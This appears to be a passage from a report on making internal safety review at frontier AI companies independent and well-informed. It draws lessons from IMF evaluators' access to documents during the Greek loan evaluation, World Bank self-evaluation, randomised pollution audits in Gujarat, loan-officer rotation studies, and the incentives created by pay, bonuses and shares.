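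No frontier developer is publicly known to have an internal audit unit that covers the safety of its models. Schuett found no sign of one in 2024, but noted that companies might have structures they had not made public. Anthropic's current policy provides for regular internal reviews of its implementation but does not mention an internal audit unit, and the section of OpenAI's framework that assigns responsibilities gives no role to one. According to Not For Private Gain, the 2025 undertakings require OpenAI's board to have an audit and risk committee of independent directors, which would be a natural place for such a unit to report.

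### Who would do the auditing

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to staff that function. A company could employ the auditors itself, hire an outside firm to do all the auditing, or appoint its own head of audit who brings in specialists for particular jobs.

Reviewers employed by the company know how it works in practice, and sensitive material stays on its own systems. But outsiders may not trust a company's review of itself, and members of the safety teams, who are the obvious recruits, might have to audit their own recent work. An outside firm can start quickly, has practised methods and looks more independent. But the company has to share sensitive information with the firm, which may hope to sell it other services.

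Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house head of audit who can call on outside specialists, giving them only the evidence they need and keeping the most sensitive evidence inside the company. Specialists who rely on the company's answers instead of inspecting the evidence add expertise, but they still depend on the company's honesty. For example, when the evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, it relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions about its assumptions, not on direct inspection of the sensitive evidence.

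An AI developer could outsource its internal audit at first and bring it in-house later, which would let it start auditing before it had hired a full team. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its internal audit entirely in 2018, then shared the work with outsiders, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. The comparison is limited because a bank can choose among many experienced audit firms, and there are no established audit methods for frontier AI.

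Auditors would also have to choose whether to test the models, check the systems around them, such as access controls and monitoring, or review how the company makes decisions. Reviewing decisions costs the least and causes the least delay, and its findings stay valid longest because lines of authority change more slowly than models. But it can miss the real danger. In 2017 Equifax, an American credit reporting company, had written risk registers and incident policies, but attackers exploited known security flaws it had left unrepaired. The published rules of OpenAI and Anthropic warrant the same caution, because they describe who should decide but cannot show how well the safeguards work.

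Internal audits are also slow. Companies in most industries audit their riskiest areas about once a year, but major AI models have been appearing roughly every 110 days, so an audit of one model could be out of date before it reached the board. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest adding narrower six-to-eight-week reviews when an unexpected risk appears. Even these would be too slow for the team of twelve, whose model is due out in three weeks. Internal audit is better suited to checking whether a company's release process can be trusted than to judging each release.

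### What outside rules require inside the company

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires something close to internal audit. Gomez and colleagues explain that its eighth commitment requires companies that sign to define and document who is responsible for assessing how they identify, reduce and monitor systemic risks (risks of very large-scale harm). Companies must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. They could comply by using an internal audit unit, but they may also assign the work to other employees or to outsiders.

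OpenAI has made OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides its most capable models in the EU, responsible for complying with the Code. That company's directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes, and important changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework* go to them and to the Safety and Security Committee. However, OpenAI's published account of who decides on releases does not include the Irish directors.

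OpenAI uses the same framework to comply with California's law, which can penalise a large developer for breaking its own published rules. Not For Private Gain objects that this newer framework is weaker than the *Preparedness Framework*, partly because it does not make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging danger thresholds and safeguards. OpenAI does say in the newer framework that outside experts may help the group assess a release and that the group may propose changes to the framework. But it sets out the group's main duties in the older document, so a court might find them harder to enforce.

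The White House Accord, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, is less formal. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, paying particular attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team must check that these controls work, an outside auditor must assess them separately, and a board committee must oversee everyone involved.

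The internal team is the least independent of these. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the Accord at length, and the word "independent" describes the outside auditor and the board committee but not the internal team. The Accord does not specify who appoints the team or sets its pay, and the quoted wording does not prevent a company from staffing it with people who report to the head of the product unit.

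The team must also ensure that "any issues are remediated". This duty may make the team more effective, since someone will be responsible for repairs, but internal auditors normally leave repairs to managers. A team that has to fix a fault has a reason to report that the repair worked. The board committee could correct for this by meeting the team without managers present, although the Accord does not require such meetings.

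After a meeting on 3 December 2026, the White House announced that the signatories had agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the same date, they are to announce a process for introducing controls that monitor how their models behave and stop them from entering other systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the teams could start work a month before there are agreed standards to check the controls against.

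The companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each committee may receive different evidence. It does not define "independent" either. This matters at OpenAI, where most of the nonprofit's directors also help run the company they are supposed to oversee.

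## Getting information from the unit under review

Reviewers with a right to see a document may still never see it, because someone has to know that it exists, find it and hand it over, and that person often works for the unit under review. The IMF has had written rules on its evaluators' access to information since 2002, but in 2015 and 2016, when the evaluators studied the IMF's loans to Greece, Ireland and Portugal, they waited more than a year for some documents and never found others.

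### Four routes and how they fail

Reviewers can ask for documents, search the data systems themselves, interview staff or sit in on meetings.

A request for documents works only if the reviewers know roughly what to ask for. Suppose the review team asks the product unit for its test results on a new model that is due out in three weeks. The engineers send the final results but not the runs they abandoned halfway, because nobody asked for those. If the team asks for everything instead, the engineers have a fair excuse to take their time. An answer that arrives in the fourth week is too late for the reviewers to use before the release, even if the engineer who sent it was only busy.

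If the twelve reviewers can search the training logs themselves, they may find the abandoned runs without anyone mentioning them. This is a big advantage because the people under review no longer decide what is relevant. But a log contains only what someone set it up to record. If two engineers agreed over lunch to ignore an odd result, the reviewers could search the logs for weeks without finding out.

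Interviews can bring out the reasons for a decision, since people often remember them long after they have lost the paperwork. But people may also have good reasons to keep quiet. An engineer whose manager knows about the interview may say only what the manager would like to hear, and one who changed projects a year ago may have forgotten.

Reviewers who attend the unit's meetings hear the arguments before anyone edits them for the minutes, and they learn which documents to ask for next. But staff may talk less freely with a reviewer in the room, or may settle the matter beforehand and use the meeting to confirm it.

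### What IMF staff must hand over

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's 2025 policy has rules for documents, interviews and meetings. The office normally requests documents and data from departments in writing and tries to keep its requests specific. Staff must comply, but they may withhold legally privileged information, documents containing personal information about employees or job candidates, and confidential communications within management's "zone of privacy".

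The zone of privacy covers confidential communications that the Managing Director, who heads the IMF's staff, and the deputies have with people or institutions outside the IMF. It also covers communications within and between their immediate offices, though apparently not a memo that a department sends them. The zone could matter to a study of lending, while legal privilege and personnel files rarely would matter much. When the IMF lends alongside other institutions, its head may settle important points privately with theirs, and the evaluators have no right to see those exchanges. Most chief executives would probably insist on some such protection, and the IMF's version is at least fairly narrow.

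If a department and the evaluators disagree about a request, the chair of the Executive Board's Evaluation Committee mediates. The evaluators can then appeal to the Board, which makes the final decision. A department can therefore delay handing over a document but cannot withhold it on its own authority. The policy sets no deadline for the mediation or the appeal, so the delay could be long.

The office contacts staff directly to arrange interviews, without telling managers, the Board or colleagues. Staff must accept these interviews, and the office keeps their views confidential. The office also runs anonymous surveys, which staff may decline to answer.

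The evaluators can attend Board meetings that bear on their current or likely future work, unless the Board has restricted attendance. If their presence might discourage frank discussion, the committee's chair considers whether they should attend and can ask the full Board to decide. The policy gives them no similar right to attend staff meetings, where much of the analysis behind a loan is developed. Its rules on dealing with staff also don't mention direct use of the IMF's data systems, so on paper the evaluators mostly depend on other people to look up information for them.

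### Greece, Ireland and Portugal

In 2010 and 2011 the IMF agreed to lend to Greece, Ireland and Portugal together with the European Commission and the European Central Bank. The three countries accounted for nearly 80% of the IMF's lending over the financial years 2011 to 2014. The Greek loan of May 2010 was the most controversial. The IMF's rules allowed such a large loan only if there was a high probability that the country could sustain its debts, and Greece did not meet that test. The Board approved the loan anyway, without first making Greece's creditors accept losses, and changed the rule in the same decision. Staff had put the change inside the loan document without warning the Board beforehand.

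In early 2015, the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office set out to examine how the IMF had made such decisions, and it published *The IMF and the Crises in Greece, Ireland, and Portugal* in 2016.

The evaluators first faced a dispute over whether they could do the evaluation at all, because their founding terms required them to avoid interfering with current lending programmes. The IMF had cancelled the first Greek loan in 2012 but replaced it with a second, which was still running. Several Executive Directors, who sit on the IMF's Board, and other senior officials argued that the second loan continued the first, so any evaluation of the IMF's work in Greece would break the rules. Most Directors disagreed, and the evaluation went ahead, but it covered only the three programmes that had ended before 2015.

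The objection seems weak. In 2002 the Board had strongly supported evaluating a loan to Brazil that was still running. Countries in the deepest trouble are the most likely to need a second loan, so the objectors' reading would have delayed review longest where the first loan had worked worst. Some Directors criticised the evaluators for waiting so long.

The evaluators won the dispute, but the lack of consensus on the Board left them unsure how much help to expect from staff. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's own account, *Friction by Design and Other Structural Issues That Have Hampered Independent Evaluation*, describes difficulty interviewing some staff and repeated objections to the project's methods and consultants. Some staff had already been wary of the evaluators, avoiding the office's seminars for fear that colleagues would see them there.

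Staff handed over a large volume of documents. But they had prepared many others outside the regular channels and sometimes kept them in personal files. The evaluators could hardly have asked for these by name, because the official filing system contained no trace of them. On some sensitive matters, nobody could find any written record, even with generous help from staff.

The evaluators took the problem to Christine Lagarde, then the Managing Director. Boorman (2016) reports in *Summary of Views of a High-Level Advisory Panel* that staff were told to cooperate fully, in line with the office's terms of reference. But when a panel of outside advisers met in London on 7 April 2016 to discuss a draft of the evaluation, staff still had not released some material that the evaluators considered important.

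The panel thought the Greek case was the most serious. It discussed several possible reasons for the reluctance, including the confidentiality practices of the IMF's European partners. Groups of IMF staff had also produced extremely sensitive studies of whether Greece could repay its debts and whether forcing losses on its creditors would spread the crisis to other countries. Fifteen years after the IMF set up the office, some panel members still had to ask who had the final authority to decide which documents staff could withhold.

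In April, the Board's Evaluation Committee clarified the terms on which the evaluators could see staff documents about informal Board meetings, and staff supplied the documents late that month. In late May and early June, the evaluators also gained access to confidential documents on the IMF's contingency planning in 2010 and 2011. By then they had sent a draft of the report to staff for comment, and the Board was due to discuss the final version on 19 July. The evaluators added the new information to the final report, but the advisers in London had given their views without it, and there was little time to follow up leads.

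Even then, the IMF Independent Evaluation Office would not claim to have seen every relevant document. In some cases it could not determine who had made a decision or what information had been available, and it could not separate the roles of management and staff. These gaps are serious because the evaluation was mainly about how the IMF made its decisions.

Incomplete records also make some of the findings harder to interpret. For example, before the IMF announced the programmes, its management and staff had estimates of how much money the countries needed, but the evaluators found no evidence that anyone had given these to the Board, even orally. This could mean that nobody told the Directors or that nobody wrote it down. The interviews suggest the first explanation, because some Directors complained that they had learned more from the press than from informal Board meetings. The evaluators'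 conclusion that the Board played only a "perfunctory" part in the key decisions therefore seems well supported.

The evaluators had a weaker case for recommending new procedures to limit political intervention in the IMF's technical analysis. Lagarde agreed that the analysis should be independent but rejected the premise that politics had intruded, arguing that the evaluators had not established it. She may have been right, and the missing records might not have shown otherwise. But a lack of proof is weaker evidence in an organisation's favour when its own staff have kept poor records and released others late.

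### The protocol that followed

The Board noted the evaluators' difficulty "with concern" and backed their call for clearer rules. The evaluators wanted guidelines on how staff and management record important decisions and on access to confidential documents, including how long the IMF could withhold those that were still sensitive.

The IMF did more to give its evaluators access to records than to ensure that records were kept. Its *Implementation Plan in Response to the Executive Board-Endorsed Recommendations* (2017) promised a protocol for cooperation between staff and evaluators. It also confirmed that evaluators could see records of informal Board sessions, including transcripts, and estimated that preparing and keeping the transcripts would take one extra full-time employee. For decisions by staff and management, however, the plan kept the existing record-keeping processes. This is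 a strange omission, since a right of access doesn't help evaluators if the decisions were never documented.

The IMF's protocol, *Staff Cooperation with the Independent Evaluation Office*, was a memo from the Managing Director to all staff that replaced the 2002 guidance. It addresses several ways that requests fail. The evaluators set a target date for each request, and a department that expects to miss it should contact them early. The Managing Director encourages staff to volunteer relevant documents that the evaluators have not requested, which helps when the evaluators don't know what exists. Staff may also bring documents to an interview, and the evaluators will not reveal who supplied them.

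The memo ends by answering questions that a nervous employee might ask. Employees do not have to tell their supervisors about a request or get permission to respond. They cannot decline an interview on the grounds that they have little to say, and they should not hide information that reflects badly on the IMF.

These are good rules, but the memo mentions no penalty for breaking them. It also allows an employee who worries that sharing a strictly confidential document would interfere with the IMF's operations to refer the request to the Strategy, Policy, and Review Department, which then looks for a solution with the evaluators. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Cooperation with IMF Staff* calls this department a facilitator. But the department also presents the staff's official response to evaluations, and in an earlier survey it came out as the most defensive department towards the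 evaluators, so it is not a very neutral go-between. The evaluators can still take a dispute to the committee's chair and then to the Board.

The argument over scope could also happen again. *Time for a reboot at a critical time for multilateralism* (Kaberuka, Chia and Meyersson, 2018), an outside review of the evaluation office, praised management for reminding staff to cooperate, but found the wording on current programmes still ambiguous and asked the Board to review it. The 2025 policy quotes the same wording, but adds a procedure in which evaluators and staff consult informally on a cut-off date for each evaluation, with the committee's chair mediating if necessary.

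The procedure should prevent some disputes, though it gives the people under review a say in setting the cutoff for evidence. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's insider account suggests a simpler rule: evaluators could study any programme that ended at least six months earlier. That rule would have prevented the Greek dispute, because the first Greek loan had ended almost three years before the evaluation started.

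### Checking the unit's own account

The IMF's evaluators gather their own evidence and do not validate the reports that staff write about their own work. At the World Bank, validating these reports is a large part of the evaluators' job. When a Bank project closes, the lending side writes a completion report that describes and rates the results. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group then checks every report and gives its own rating. It completed 307 such reviews in the 2025 financial year.

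In these desk reviews, the reviewers work from documents and do not visit the project. The group makes field visits when it validates the work of two other parts of the World Bank Group, one that invests in private companies and one that insures investors.

A desk reviewer can check whether the evidence in a report supports its claims. Suppose a completion report credits a new road with cutting travel times. The reviewer may notice that nobody measured travel times before the road opened, and lower the rating. But if the road also flooded some nearby farms and the report leaves this out, the reviewer will probably never hear of it. Because the lending staff decide which evidence the reviewer starts with, the reviewer is in a much weaker position than the IMF's evaluators, who can at least question the people involved and ask for documents those people did not choose.

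In *Behind the Mirror* (2016), the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group examined how well this system works. It interviewed 110 managers and staff, held focus groups and workshops, and analysed project data. It found that staff mostly met the formal requirements, and that many specialists considered the system as good as or better than those of comparable organisations. But staff tended to treat the reports as a compliance exercise, which made the reports less candid. The lessons they recorded were often too generic to use, or avoided critical problems inside the Bank.

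When evaluators lowered a rating, inadequate evidence was a factor in 70% of cases. A lower rating therefore often means that lending staff have not shown that a project succeeded, rather than that evaluators found it had failed. Evidence was generally poor. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Self-Evaluation and Learning* found that around 30% of projects had satisfactory monitoring and evaluation, a share that had not changed for years.

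Bank staff call the difference between their own rating of a project and the evaluators' rating the "disconnect". Managers track it and put pressure on teams whose ratings the evaluators often lower. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group concluded that the attention to ratings and disconnects had become excessive and distracted people from learning. Project leaders also had too little incentive to report problems while there was still time to fix them, and ratings given during a project tended to be optimistic.

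A small disconnect is also hard to interpret. Lending staff may have become more honest, or they may have learned to write reports that pass a desk review. The two ratings are based largely on the same evidence, so they can agree closely and both be wrong. Any errors may also carry over into the group's larger evaluations, many of which draw on these validations.

The researchers were partly judging their own colleagues, because the evaluators had helped management design and run the system. *Behind the Mirror* acknowledges that the evaluators share the blame. It recommends making better use of the reports and rewarding teams for finding and fixing problems. These recommendations seem sensible, but even a more candid report would be the lending staff's own account, so someone would still have to visit a few of the roads to check it.

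Self-evaluation can also be slow. IMF policy required staff to complete their own evaluation of the Portuguese programme within a year of its end in June 2014. They were still writing it in May 2016, so a reviewer limited to checking that evaluation could not have started.

### What AI companies have written down

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules are clearest on documents. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can ask for more evidence about a model's safeguards, and Anthropic's staff check draft risk reports for missing evidence. Neither company appears to have published a general duty to hand over documents like the IMF's, which has a short list of exceptions and allows appeals to the board.

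Reviewers' direct use of data systems is only partly documented. Reviewers who can test a model themselves, as OpenAI's staff do before a release, have much better evidence than those who only read the product unit's report. But tests on a finished model may not show what happened during its training, and neither company's published rules seem to promise safety reviewers access to the training logs.

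Interviews and meetings are barely covered. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the company's safety policy, but that depends on someone coming forward, whereas the IMF's evaluators can choose whom to question. Schuett's suggestion that internal auditors sit in when developers discuss test results is only a proposal.

Safety reviewers may see far more in practice than these rules entitle them to. People who work for the same company often share documents and chat channels, and a message to a friendly engineer can get them more information than a formal request. But a manager can withdraw this informal access without breaking any rule, and is most likely to do so when the material is sensitive. Outside evaluators who work inside an AI company have to negotiate their access in advance, so they may get firmer terms than the company's own staff.

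The power to delay a release may be more useful than any of these rights. The chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee testified that its requests for more information had held up some models, and the prospect of delay gives the product unit a strong reason to answer quickly. The IMF's evaluators had no such power, because the IMF had paid out the money years before they asked for the documents. With three weeks until release, a right of appeal would do little for the team of twelve, because the board may not meet until after the release. A rule that the model cannot be released until the product unit has answered the team's questions would help much more.

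## Pay, budgets and careers

Even if the product unit answers every question from the team of twelve, a reviewer who discovers that the new model's safeguards fail more often than its engineers believe still has to decide whether to put this in the report. Including it may delay the launch and annoy the executive who decides on the reviewer's promotion, and perhaps nobody will ever notice if the reviewer leaves it out.

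### When a self-interested reviewer reports bad news

Reviewers who care only about their own interests will report a problem if

p × L > C

where p is the chance that someone later discovers the omission, L is what the reviewer would lose if that happened, and C is what the reviewer loses by reporting. L might include a job or a professional reputation. C might include a smaller bonus, a missed promotion or a month of frosty lunches.

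If L is 100 and C is 20, in any unit, a reviewer who stays silent loses 100 × p on average, where p is the chance of discovery, and one who reports loses 20. The reviewer therefore reports only if p is greater than 0.2. If p is 10%, the average loss from staying silent is 10, so the reviewer keeps quiet.

An organisation can raise p, the chance that an omission is discovered, by having someone else repeat part of the work. Suppose a second team repeats a random 30% of the tests and notices any omission in them. The chance of discovery rises from 10% to 37%, which is enough to make the reviewer report the problem. The chance of being re-checked also grows with each report. If each report has a 20% chance of a re-check, someone who hides a problem in ten reports has an 89% chance of facing at least one.

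The organisation can also lower C by having someone outside the product units decide the reviewer's pay. If C falls from 20 to 5, the reviewer reports whenever p exceeds 0.05. C probably won't fall to zero, because the reviewer still has to work with the people whose launch is now late.

Making L larger is less promising, especially for rare disasters. If only a serious accident would expose the omission, and the chance of one is 1 in 100, L would have to exceed 2,000 for the reviewer to report the problem. No employer can take that much from an employee, and the employee may have left before the accident happens. An AI developer that waits for accidents to reveal its reviewers' omissions therefore gives them very little reason to be candid.

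The inequality doesn't account for the many people who report bad news even when doing so is against their interests. It also leaves out self-deception, such as persuading oneself that a worrying test result is only noise. But it helps identify where an organisation relies entirely on its reviewers' consciences.

### Why a fixed salary may not be enough

Paying reviewers the same whatever they report is a simple way to lower C. But this works only if nobody can secretly reward them, as Tirole showed in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985).

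In Tirole's main example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. An engineer inspects a sample and tells the owner how many are bad. The owner can see only that the parts have arrived, and would like to pay the worker less when the engineer finds many faults, so that the worker takes more care. If the owner can see every payment, paying the engineer a fixed salary is enough, because the engineer then has no reason to lie.

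Now suppose the worker and the engineer can make a deal that the owner can't see. The worker loses money whenever the engineer reports faults, so the worker gains by offering the engineer part of that money to report fewer. The engineer's salary is the same either way, so even a small favour is enough to persuade them. In this example the engineer's reports become worthless, and the owner would do better not to hire an engineer.

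If the reviewer would get a favour worth F for staying silent, they report only if p × L > C + F. With L at 100, C at 20 and a 50% chance of discovery, the reviewer would report if there were no favour, but a favour worth more than 30 would keep them silent. Before a big launch, the product unit could easily gain far more than 30 from the reviewer's silence.

Tirole expects that the favour usually isn't money. A product unit can offer a reviewer quick help with an experiment, praise to the right executive, or a job next year. This can happen without anyone intending a bribe, because engineers naturally help people they like, and they may like a reviewer less after a review delays a launch.

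Tirole suggests that long relationships make such deals easier, which may be one reason organisations hire consultants and move civil servants between posts. The owner can also tie the engineer's pay to something that reveals quality later, such as how well the parts perform. Tirole's evidence that these coalitions exist is fairly informal. It includes the sociologist Michel Crozier's finding that foremen in the French tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers and told managers little about the workshops. Later researchers measured how reviewers respond when their incentives change.

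### The auditors of Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that are likely to pollute heavily must hire an auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The factories in this study each chose and paid a private firm to do the audit. The regulator could strip dishonest auditors of their licences, but it distrusted the audits and mostly reviewed them only as a formality. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

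*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a different system, run with the regulator. The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks.

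In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, so average pay stayed the same.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges repeated readings at some of the ordinary plants too, without warning the auditors there. The results for particles in boiler smoke show how the auditors had been cheating. The table gives the share of readings just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of the limit).

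| Plants | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Auditors at the ordinary plants seem to have invented many readings low enough to pass but not so low that they looked odd. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced false reports by about 80%.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore can't be due only to better auditors joining the scheme. It also suggests that reviewers who grow close to their clients aren't inevitably biased, since these auditors changed their reports when their incentives changed.

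The plants also cut pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, mainly because the dirtiest plants had cleaned up. The size of the fall is less certain because it depends partly on a few very high readings at ordinary plants. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the difference fell to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

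The main limitation is that random assignment, central payment and re-checks were introduced together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped just as the accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had an effect. But the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else that changed at the start of the second year could have caused the jump.

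Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the package depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the re-checks. Without re-checks, plants could undo the effect of higher pay with side payments, much as in Tirole's example. This argument for adopting the whole package seems right, but it is not a result of the experiment.

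The Gujarat audits differ from internal safety review in two important ways. The Gujarat auditors were outsiders, and they took measurements that a second person could repeat. A safety team can rerun many of its tests on an AI model, but it is harder to re-check a reviewer's judgement that the tests missed something.

Some evidence suggests that distance from customers also matters among employees of the same company. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of a credit rating agency whose surveillance team judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The study covered only one agency, but the surveillance team resembles an AI company's safety team more closely than a factory's outside auditor does.

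### The loan officer's successor

A successor can re-check a predecessor's work as part of their ordinary job. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), in *Information and incentives inside the firm*, studied a multinational bank in Argentina that recommended handing each borrower to a new loan officer after three years. Its officers recommended how much to lend to a firm and also rated the risk that the firm would not repay, so they were partly rating their own work. A poor rating could suggest that they had lent unwisely.

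The detailed figures come from the study's April 2008 draft, and some may have changed before publication. The study covers 100 loan officers and 1,248 firms. Officers were rarely replaced early in their relationship with a firm, but a relationship that had lasted 34 months had a 58% chance of ending within the next three months. Because the timing depended on when the relationship began, the study could separate the threat of a handover from changes in the firm's health. It also compared the bank's ratings with those that other banks gave the same firms in the same month.

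By the end of the second year, the officers' ratings added very little to predictions of default. After allowing for the other banks' ratings, firms with the second-best rating were no more likely to default within a year than firms with the best one. At the end of the third year, when a handover was near, they were 28 percentage points more likely to default. Officers had rated weak firms too generously, and they corrected those ratings before a successor could.

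The same pattern appeared even when the officer kept the firm, so the threat of a handover was enough to change the ratings. A separate rating, calculated by computer without the officers' judgement, showed no such pattern, so the firms themselves probably had not changed.

Hertzberg and colleagues couldn't see the officers' pay, so they measured success by the number of firms each officer managed. Officers who downgraded a firm in the third year went on to manage about 15% fewer firms. If a successor exposed the bad news instead, the first officer's career suffered two to four times as much. Successors who reported the bad news within their first six months did not suffer career damage for it.

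These results suggest rough values for the inequality. If L is two to four times C, a self-interested officer should report once the chance of exposure passes a threshold between 25% and 50%. A handover that is probably weeks away could make exposure that likely if successors are fairly good at spotting trouble. When the handover is a year away, the officer can hope that the firm recovers first. C is close to zero for the successor, because nobody blames them for a loan made before they arrived.

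The threat had little effect on the oldest quarter of officers, who were over 38, perhaps because their reputations were already secure. In the year before a likely handover, the bank's lending to these firms rose by roughly 40% relative to other banks' lending, apparently because it could now tell good borrowers from bad ones. A safety team might cite this result to a product unit that regards candour as an obstacle to business.

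The study covered one division of one bank, though, and the researchers could not tell whether handovers every two years or every five would have worked better. The officers were also not independent reviewers, so the study is more relevant to how honestly a product unit reports on itself, or how a safety team might judge safeguards it helped to design.

Rotation can also do harm. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, studied a state-owned Indian bank that also moved its loan officers after three years. The loans were one-year crop loans to farmers who kept no financial records, so officers relied heavily on their own impressions of a farmer's trustworthiness. Loans that officers made in their last six months before a move were 10% more likely to default than earlier ones, compared with 18% for the last three months and 22% for the last month.

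Bhowal and colleagues think that both officers were slacking. The departing officer chose borrowers carelessly because the loan would fail after the handover, and the new officer could blame the departing one. Managers could not easily tell who was at fault. But departing officers were less willing to lend to farmers who had defaulted before, since a successor could find the earlier default in the bank's records. So rotation encouraged care only where records could prove what the officer had known.

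An AI company that rotates its reviewers would need to keep the raw test results and a dated note of each important judgement. Otherwise the new reviewer can't tell whether the previous one hid a problem, missed it or never had a chance to see it.

### Bonuses

A bonus can discourage a reviewer from reporting problems even if nobody threatens them. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* examined almost a quarter of a million applications for personal and other retail loans. Loan officers whose pay depended on how much they lent significantly manipulated the bank's internal ratings, even though a formula calculated them from supposedly objective data. Poorly performing officers did this more towards the end of the year. The incentives reduced the bank's return on equity (its profit relative to shareholders' money) by 1.5 percentage points.

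Fixed test thresholds may not be enough to keep an AI company's safety review independent, because people who gain from a model passing may still influence which data go into the test.

If an internal auditor's bonus depended on company profits, the auditor would lose money from any finding that reduced those profits. The loss might be small, because one audit rarely changes a large company's profits much. A bonus for meeting a launch date would be a much bigger problem, since a single unfavourable report could delay the launch and cost the auditor the whole bonus.

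Paying auditors for each fault they find would create the opposite problem, since they could earn more by reporting trivial faults. Hertzberg and colleagues similarly warn that rewarding loan officers for downgrades would distort their advice on lending. Gujarat's bonus avoided this by rewarding accuracy, but someone had to repeat the measurements to check it. Without such checks, a fixed salary is probably safest, though Tirole's example shows that it isn't enough by itself.

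### Where a reviewer's career leads

The IMF's evaluation office recruits some of its staff from the rest of the IMF, and they usually have to think about going back. In a survey for a 2013 outside review of the office, only 12% of IMF staff believed that working there was an effective way to advance a career at the IMF. Among senior staff, who have more say over other people's careers, the figure was 5%. The reviewers also heard that some managers had discouraged staff from applying.

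The survey measured beliefs and did not follow anyone's career. Some of the other 88% may have had no opinion or thought that a post in the office made no difference. But beliefs are enough to keep ambitious people from applying, and they may make those who do apply more careful about whom they criticise.

Until recently, the IMF's promotion rules gave these beliefs some support. The Director of the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office could promote an economist, but the rest of the IMF did not recognise the promotion when the economist returned. The office accepts that this had a clear rationale, because promotions elsewhere in the IMF involved review panels and several rounds of competition. An agreement in early 2015 allowed returning staff to keep a promotion for a one-year trial. If the new department did not accept the promotion after that, the staff member went back to their old grade.

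The agreement was an improvement, but it gave the final decision to a department that the economist might have criticised. It had not been tested when the office described it, and only about one person a year was returning from the office to the IMF. The IMF may have changed the rule since.

A simple remedy would be to have the same kind of panel, with a majority from outside the departments under review, decide promotions in the evaluation office. The rest of the IMF would then have less reason to doubt a promotion, and no single department could revoke it. The office could also hire only outsiders, who have no IMF career to protect, but it would lose people who know which documents to ask for.

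Some companies use internal audit as a training post for future managers. A promising employee spends a few years there, learns how different parts of the company work, and then takes a job running one of them. This can attract able people to audit and produce managers who understand controls. But an auditor who hopes to move to the sales department next year has a good reason not to upset its head.

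A job offer of this kind can work like the hidden favour in Tirole's example. The offer need not be explicit, and the auditor may soften a finding without being asked. The risk is greatest when the head of the audited unit chooses whom to hire. It is smaller when a central panel makes appointments and the auditor cannot join a unit soon after reviewing it.

### Shares, computing time and job moves at AI companies

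None of these researchers studied an AI developer, so applying their findings to one takes some guesswork. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* collected accounts from people who had left OpenAI by May 2024. These accounts illustrate how money and computing power might influence safety staff, but they come from a few former employees of one company, where conditions may have changed since.

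AI companies often pay employees partly in shares. Suppose a safety reviewer owns shares worth $1 million and expects an unfavourable report to reduce their value by 2%. Reporting would then cost the reviewer $20,000. But if a hidden flaw later caused a scandal that halved the share price, the reviewer would lose $500,000. A reviewer who cared only about the value of the shares should therefore report if the chance of such a scandal is above 4%.

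Reviewers who own company shares have roughly the same interests as other shareholders, who want to avoid scandals, so the shares don't always encourage them to stay silent about problems. But shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, while a dangerous model could do far more harm to everyone else. Reviewers who expect to sell soon have even less reason to worry about a flaw that may take years to come to light.

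The company's power over employees' shares may matter more than the share price. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, said he gave up his equity so that he could criticise the company in future. Someone in that position could lose their whole holding by speaking out, not just 2% of it. This episode does not show what OpenAI's terms are now. Any developer could remove this pressure by promising in its contracts never to cancel or restrict shares because of criticism.

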